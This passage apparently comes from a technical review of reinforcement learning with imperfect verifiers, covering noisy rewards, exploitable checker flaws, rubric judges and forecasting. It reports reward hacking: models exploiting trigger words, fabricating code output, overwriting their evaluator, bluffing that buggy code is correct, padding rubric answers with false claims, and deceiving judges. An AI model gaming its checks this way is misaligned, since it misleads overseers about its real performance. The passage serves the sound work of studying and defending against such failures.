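$$J = (1-\rho^{-}) - \rho^{+} = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-},$$

which is 0.7 here. It would be 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. If it is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index.

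Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The gap between those rates doesn't depend on how often the model is right, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong does. If 300 of 1,000 attempts are right, the checker accepts 240 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 23% of accepted answers are wrong. If only 20 are right, it accepts 16 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so 86% are wrong.

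Training can still make right answers more likely over many attempts in that case, even though most of the rewards go to wrong ones. The average reward is 0.114, so right answers receive far more than average and wrong answers receive slightly less.

This assumes that every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts one particular tenth of the wrong answers and always rejects the rest. The error rates and the gap stay the same, but training will now favour the accepted wrong answers, because they always get a reward of 1 while right answers average 0.8.

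### Correcting the rewards

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^{+}}{1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}}.$$

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. These are the rewards a perfect checker would give, so the correction is unbiased.

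GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are accepted, their advantages would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58, whether or not the rewards are corrected. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the advantages.

The correction also magnifies chance variation when the gap is small. With $\rho^{+} = 0.5$ and $\rho^{-} = 0.4$, an accepted answer gets +5 and a rejected one −5. A second method avoids this and needs only the false-rejection rate. It weights accepted answers by $\rho^{-}$ and rejected ones by $\rho^{-}-1$, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the first example. Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. To estimate the false-rejection rate, the researchers send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language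 model such as TinyV. They report that both methods improved mathematical reasoning, and that the second was more stable when errors were common.

Both methods assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, so neither can correct for a checker that always accepts the same tenth of wrong answers. Those answers get the same corrected reward as right answers that the checker accepts.

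### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how GRPO changes the share $w$ of a model's attempts at a question that are wrong. In a simplified case with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, they get

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the model improves if $J$ is above zero and gets worse if it is below. Noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends up. (A model that never solves a question can't learn it, because $1-w$ is then zero.)

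They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping verdicts at random. It solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

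The results changed direction at zero, as predicted. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know how they would have ended up with more training.

The prediction also depends on training without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. With the penalty, the model settles where the penalty balances the effect of the rewards. Noise weakens that effect, so it lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

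False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. The equation predicts this for a model that is usually wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 in the third row and 0.19 in the fourth, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the fourth.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses when they trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They chose groups of attempts at random and flipped every test result in those groups. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0 reached without noise. At 30% it was two points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

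Flipping every verdict in a group does less harm than flipping the verdicts on individual attempts. A group flip reverses every advantage, so if 20% of groups are flipped, 80% still push the model the right way and 20% push it the wrong way, leaving a net signal 60% as strong. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, flipping the group gives them all the same reward and teaches the model nothing. Flipping 10% of attempts individually would reward at least one wrong attempt in 57% of such groups. In the experiments, flipping 10% of attempts individually lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while flipping 10% of groups lowered it only to 89.1.

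Some models tolerate much less noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4, where the equation predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used no clipping in training, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

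### Why random rewards can raise a score

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500, even though rewards unrelated to correctness have a $J$ of zero and should teach a model nothing. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, attributes these gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping.

Clipping limits how far one batch can change a probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping can limit how far this one falls but not how far it rises. For a word with a probability of 0.1, it can limit both. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so with clipping they strengthen, on balance, what the model already tends to write. This helps if the model's usual approach is good, which may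 be why Qwen models benefited.

A 2026 reply, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that bad answer keys do lower scores. Gupta and Joshi report that MATH-500 scores were 9 points lower when every stored answer was replaced with one of the model's own answers that had been marked wrong. Zhang notes that test questions in a model's training text can exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning. A higher score after training on random rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from them.

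### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't exploit randomly flipped verdicts, because nothing it writes makes a flip more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers with flaws that a model could exploit. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on decimal sums, so that they could also check every answer exactly.

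| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

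Gupta and Joshi give figures for the two trigger words. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up the code's output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the "python" model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

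Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would give to attempts containing the trigger. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A trigger that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.96, while a trigger that appears only in wrong attempts has one of −0.58.

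They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made the model collapse, while those with a positive conditional advantage usually stopped it from improving. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

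False rejections did much less harm, even when extremely common. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated English words that made the language detector err. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Using a perfect checker at one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every other step. The models usually kept using the trigger but also learned to do the sums. Real checkers have messier flaws than these planted ones, and the experiments covered only arithmetic.

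### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

Zhang studied flaws that nobody had planted. The original MBPP exercises have about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more to each. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward for some copies and the extra tests for others. Zhang chose the main analysis and its success criteria before the experiment.

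After 400 steps, training rewards were 8.4 points higher with the original tests. On new exercises scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.2 points worse, and the likely maximum gap in the analysis was 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no large loss.

These errors were systematic, since weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. But the models had no simple trick to learn. The wrong output that earned the most reward came from 55 different programs, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and these didn't become more common during training, even in a run continued to 800 steps.

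This probably explains much of the contrast with the planted triggers. "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, but a program that mishandles an untested input in one exercise doesn't help with the next. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a shortcut that works across many exercises.

The extra tests had faults too. Of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed them, Zhang judged only 48% to be definitely wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests or time limits.

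Developers can find weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Training also tended to reward more of these programs on exercises with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### How the sources compare

The effect of an error depends on what a model can do to earn the undeserved reward.

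| Source | Common error | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Boxes drawn with a margin, or missing objects | The model copies the annotators' habits |
| Game rules | Few errors in the result, but bad moves share the credit for a win | Slow learning, with weaknesses in positions that rarely occur |
| Knowledge base, closed-world reading | Rejects true claims that have no entry | The model avoids those claims |
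| Answer key with a rule-based matcher | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Slower learning, and answers in the key's format |
| Language model as checker | Accepts empty answers or stock phrases | Collapse if the model finds one |
| Proof checker | Accepts proofs of mistranslated theorems | Wasted effort, or a habit of looking for contradictions |
| Test suite | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs | Inflated rewards, with little measured harm in short runs |

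Language models are the riskiest checkers in the table because a single phrase can fool them on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

The quality of the checker model also matters. When Plesner and colleagues used a language model to predict test results, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter checker but only 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller checker, Qwen3 8B's true score then fell while its rewards rose. They ran each version only once.

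A test suite is just as risky if the model can edit it. Gupta and Joshi report that one small model, Phi-4-mini, learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and ended up solving 1.2% of the problems.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when rewards rise while correctness falls. They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that it accepts and $h$ the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of attempts that are right is then $a(1-h)$, and it falls when

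$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up more of the accepted attempts, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more attempts. For example, if the checker goes from accepting 50% of attempts to 60%, and the share of those that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up by 10 points but correct answers fall from 40% to 36% of all attempts.

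A developer who sees only the rewards would think the model had improved. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the questions, answers, verdicts and model parameters can't show whether it really had. Training would produce the same record whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because it never uses the truth. More training with the same checker doesn't help.

The proof covers only monitors with no information about correctness beyond the record. A person who sees that the checker accepted a lone brace knows the answer is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues call such judgements audits and use them to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

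A small audit can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. If 23% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 100 of them at random will usually estimate that share to within about eight points. But if only one accepted answer in 1,000 uses a trick, the same check has a 90% chance of missing it. Since training can make a rare trick common, developers need to repeat audits as the model changes.

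### Learning only from rejections

If a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances aren't, a developer can train on the rejections alone. Xu and colleagues, who studied such one-sided checks, propose a method called Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO). It makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. By default, the strength of the push against a rejected attempt $y$ is proportional to

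$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{1+\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^{\beta}},$$

where $c$ of the $G$ attempts passed and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push weakens. If two of eight attempts pass, the first factor is 0.25. If none pass, it is zero, because the checker has given no sign of what the model should write instead. The second factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the attempt becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value.

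Across five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. For Qwen3-8B, NOPO raised the average from 44.9% to 52.1%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%. A problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. This scoring favours methods that keep a model's answers varied, and it doesn't show how often a single attempt would be right.

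NOPO would be a poor choice with a strict answer matcher, because the model would learn to avoid right answers in unexpected forms.

### When rewards teach a model to bluff

A developer can also change the reward for each verdict. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a task in which a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give an input, and it earns a reward of $r$ if the function fails on that input. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, even when it is wrong, because tests can't confirm it.

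On a buggy function, then, the model can bluff for a certain reward of $b$, or look for a failing input and succeed with probability $p$. Looking pays more on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of the models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. With $r = 1$, a reward of 0.8 for "correct" gives a ratio of $0.735/0.8 \approx 0.92$ and favours bluffing, while a reward of 0.7 gives $0.735/0.7 = 1.05$ and favours honesty. Kalai and colleagues use the same kind of comparison in their condition for when to guess.

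Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, on logic puzzles, and on arithmetic problems where the model could say "I don't know". No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in near-constant bluffing. Some runs that started just below 1 also stayed honest, because the models got better at the honest task during training, which raised $p$.

To show that improvement mattered, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. Both gave the same average reward at the start. In one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first moved towards bluffing and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. All four lottery runs collapsed because better answers did not increase the reward.

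Collapsed models may still have been able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In the simpler logic puzzles, a linear probe (a basic classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could identify the right verdict even after the model had stopped giving it.

Setting the reward for "buggy" too high causes the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding honest answers generously at first, then reducing the reward once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while runs trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

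## Tasks that no checker covers: transfer, rubrics and resolved forecasts

A program can check the date of a treaty or the usual dose of a drug, but not whether the treaty caused a war or whether a particular patient should take the drug. Much of what people ask about history, medicine, policy and their own lives requires this kind of judgement. Checks such as FActScore can verify the factual claims in an answer but not the judgement based on them.

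Developers have tried three approaches to tasks that no checker covers. They train models on mathematics and code and hope the skills carry over, have experts write down what a good answer should contain, or ask models to predict events and then wait for the results.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, rewarding answers that matched the key, and then tested it on other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same model on the same collection of problems. These are the scores, in percent, on seven of the tests that both teams used:

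| Test | Before (2025) | After (2025) | Before (2026) | After (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 |
| Medical exam questions (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 53.6 |
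| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 29.1 |

Performance on science, programming and planning improved in both studies. The planning gain was 55 points in one and 12 in the other, and almost all of that difference came from the untrained model's score. The untrained model may already have been able to plan but not given its answers in the form that the 2025 scoring expected. Scores on the medical questions, which are the closest to tasks that lack a checker, rose by only 2.6 and 0.9 points.

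The results in the last two rows moved in opposite directions. The 2025 run also improved mathematical performance far more, reaching 55.7% on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1%, so the amount of training may explain some of the disagreement.

The results also depend on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, on the same problems. Its science score fell by 2 points and its planning score by 4. Its score for calling software tools rose by 9 points, while Qwen's fell by 8. In one failure, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the call.

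Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most models' gains in mathematics had not transferred to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those that imitated worked solutions. When the team itself trained Qwen to imitate a larger model's solutions, Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to as low as 41.4%.

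Other studies found less transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Base on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but that logic and puzzles mostly needed their own training data. Training on other subjects may therefore help mathematics more than training on mathematics helps other subjects.

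Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies that training favours. Let $M$ be the strategies that work on a new question and $S$ the ones that training favours on questions like it. In an idealised version of their model, the chance of picking a working strategy after training is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training. Suppose a model would use strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and only B and C work. It starts with a 50% chance of choosing well. If training favours A and B, the chance falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If it favours B and C, the chance rises to 100%.

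Across 240 questions with 16 responses each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question, though a larger sample might have contained it.

All these tests have stored answers or automatic scoring. They can show that training on algebra helps with planning puzzles, but we can still only guess whether it improves an explanation of the French Revolution.

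A judge's training can also transfer to other tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers on tasks with known results, then used its comparisons as rewards on tasks without them. They report that this improved instruction following more than an ordinary reward model did, but they could confirm the judge's accuracy only on the tasks with known results.

### Factual errors after reasoning training

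Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that reasoning training makes models state more falsehoods. They compared models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, and on a version of HaluEval that asks which of two answers is right. Higher scores are better:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
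| TruthfulQA | 53.0% | 45.2% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| HaluEval | 70.6% | 51.8% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| HalluQA | 59.1% | 51.1% | 53.1% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but less reasoning training. But OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training doesn't always hurt performance.

Most of the paper's other comparisons involve smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so these comparisons are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. One of these models scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would give 50%. It probably scored that low because many of its responses chose neither answer.

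To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps, which a reward for the final answer does not measure. They also offer a theory with three parts. First, the training signal is very noisy when the chance $p$ of a right answer is small. Its variance divided by the square of its mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 but 99 when $p$ is 0.01. Second, the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward. Third, if the model always gives the same wrong answer, it gets no signal to change.

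This theory explains slow learning better than it explains falsehoods, because it includes no incentive to make a false statement rather than a true one. The reward for lucky guesses that Kalai and colleagues describe is such an incentive.

Li and Ng's remedy checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they don't settle it. The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer and also adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 but includes a contradicted sentence, the words in that sentence get −1.73. A supported sentence in a failed attempt gets a positive advantage.

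Training on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its HaluEval score from 48.0% to 83.0%. The trained model also did better on HaluEval than a version trained on the same questions with rewards for final answers alone. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from familiarity, because that test takes its questions from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of the training questions. The method also needs a passage that settles the claim, and many questions in history and policy have no such passage.

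Later results don't show a consistent rise in errors. On HaluEval, mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by 5 points in one of the studies above and lowered it by 7 in the other, while Gemma's fell by 1. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5, a reasoning model, gave far fewer wrong answers than the older GPT-4o, although the two differ in many other ways.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets them. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $V_j$ is 1 when the judge says the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

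$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

Here is an invented rubric for a message from someone with chest pain, applied to one response:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | +10 | yes |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +5 | no |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | yes |

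The response scores (10 + 3 − 8)/18, or 0.28. Without the dangerous suggestion it would score 0.72. If the response also gave a made-up dose of aspirin, the score wouldn't change, because no criterion covers doses.

Judging every response during training can be expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheaper judges would suffice. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained models' answers.

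Training with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as the judge captured on average 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison achieved. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results. They also never trained a model with any of the three strongest judges, so they can't say how much better an expensive judge would have been.

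A judge's agreement with the stronger models did not reliably predict how well it would train a model. On hard HealthBench tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the stronger models about equally well, with an F1 score of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, whereas training with Qwen3 8B lowered scores.

The stronger models' verdicts aren't ground truth either. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a judge that errs 5% of the time would get 50 in a row right about one time in 13. The three models may also make the same mistakes. Plesner and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish correctness and that they didn't test for reward hacking.

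### What a rubric leaves out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied.

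With the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new medical credits at first and 65% later. A typical mistake was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the three models rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits throughout, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

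But a rising rubric score didn't mean better answers overall. The same three leading models compared the original medical model with the version trained using the stronger judge. They chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

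This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. An expert can list what an answer should mention far more easily than every way it could go wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, including false claims that no criterion covers.

This is a serious objection to the case for cheap judges. Plesner and colleagues scored their trained models with the same kind of rubric they used in training, so their results can't reveal damage that the rubrics miss. The preferences that models gave without a rubric are also only opinions, but they show that an answer can score high on a rubric without being good.

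Developers can watch for some of these problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect the trend, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. But the gap stays small if both judges make the same errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with reasoning judges scored highly partly by learning to write answers that deceived other judges too.

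### Forecasts that events settle

Nobody can check a forecast about whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March until the outcome is known. After that, the forecast can be used to train a model if the reward favours honest probabilities.

The usual choice is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is

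$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $p = q$. Suppose the true chance is 70%. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while 50% and 90% both give 0.25, and 100% gives 0.30. This kind of rule is called strictly proper because the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would be the same for forecasts of 51% and 99%.

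*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this and related work improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on real events for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day.

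Rewarding a model with the Brier score alone can make it too cautious on questions with open-ended answers, such as who will win an election. A correct answer given with low confidence gets little reward, so training does little to encourage guesses on hard questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) added a reward for correct answers. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy rose while its Brier score stayed about the same.

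*AlphaBet* (2026) has models forecast the same event on several dates and rewards every forecast. It shows that under any strictly proper score, the forecasts closest to the true probabilities have the highest expected reward. This holds only on average, and a single result is a noisy measure of a forecaster's accuracy. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% needs about 340 independent events to lead one who says 60% by two standard errors.

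Repeating questions during training creates another problem, because a model that has seen how an event turned out gets the best possible score by forecasting 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting* warns that long training can push forecasts to these extremes, and suggests remedies such as stopping early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that a reward based on one outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies that outcome.

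### Delay, disputed results and leaked answers

Forecasts about next week can be scored quickly, but many important questions take years to resolve. A forecast of a pension reform's effects in 2050 can't produce a training reward until 2050. Developers can train on short-term questions instead, but this again relies on the skill transferring to long-term ones.

Developers can also use events that have already happened. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides environments that replay past events, with 230 held out for testing. This removes the wait for outcomes but risks leaking the answer, which would make the model look better at forecasting than it is. The model may have read about the event in its training text, or a search may return an article updated afterwards. To prevent this, developers need events from after the model's training text ends, and copies of documents saved before each forecast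 date.

Some results are also disputed. If a question asks whether two countries will agree a ceasefire by June, and they announce one that collapses within hours, someone has to decide whether that counts. That decision is a human label, with the same problems as a label in ImageNet. Even random mistakes would distort the forecasts. If 5% of results were recorded the wrong way round, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a 99% chance would be about 94%.

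Forecasts also leave out many of the questions people care about most, including what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Events can show that unemployment fell after a tax cut, but not whether it would have fallen without one. A patient who recovers after taking a doctor's advice might have recovered anyway. Controlled trials can answer some of these questions for groups of people, but historical events such as those of 1914 can't be repeated under different conditions.

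### Two views of how far checking can take AI

Jason Wei, first author on the SimpleQA paper, argued in 2025 that AI will progress wherever checking takes little effort. That year, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the related argument that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions instead of from human judgements. The record in games, competition mathematics and formal proof supports these arguments. It also suggests making more questions in other fields checkable.

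Reddy and Karmakar agree that easy, reliable checking drove this progress, but they argue that human ratings, reward models and language-model judges all fail if a model optimises against them hard enough. The simplest version of their theory considers drawing $N$ candidate answers and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. If true quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain is $\rho$ times the gain from a perfect checker. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the gain of a perfect checker, however many candidates are drawn.

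In their experiments with real programs, strong judges did better than this argument suggests. They had two Claude models choose among programs without running them, then ran the programs to measure their quality. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's picks fell from 84% to 73% of what a perfect checker would have achieved. The stronger judge's picks fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. The danger therefore depends on how good the judge is at the task and how strongly training optimizes against it.

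They propose combining a fast judge with occasional real results. In one reinforcement-learning run, a fixed reward model kept giving higher scores while the programs' true performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the reward model with real test results for 10% of the programs, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed one.

The same approach could apply to medical rubrics, with physicians regularly reviewing some of the answers that the judge rates highest. But physicians' reviews are expensive and sometimes wrong, and they take much longer than running a program, which gives a definite result in seconds.
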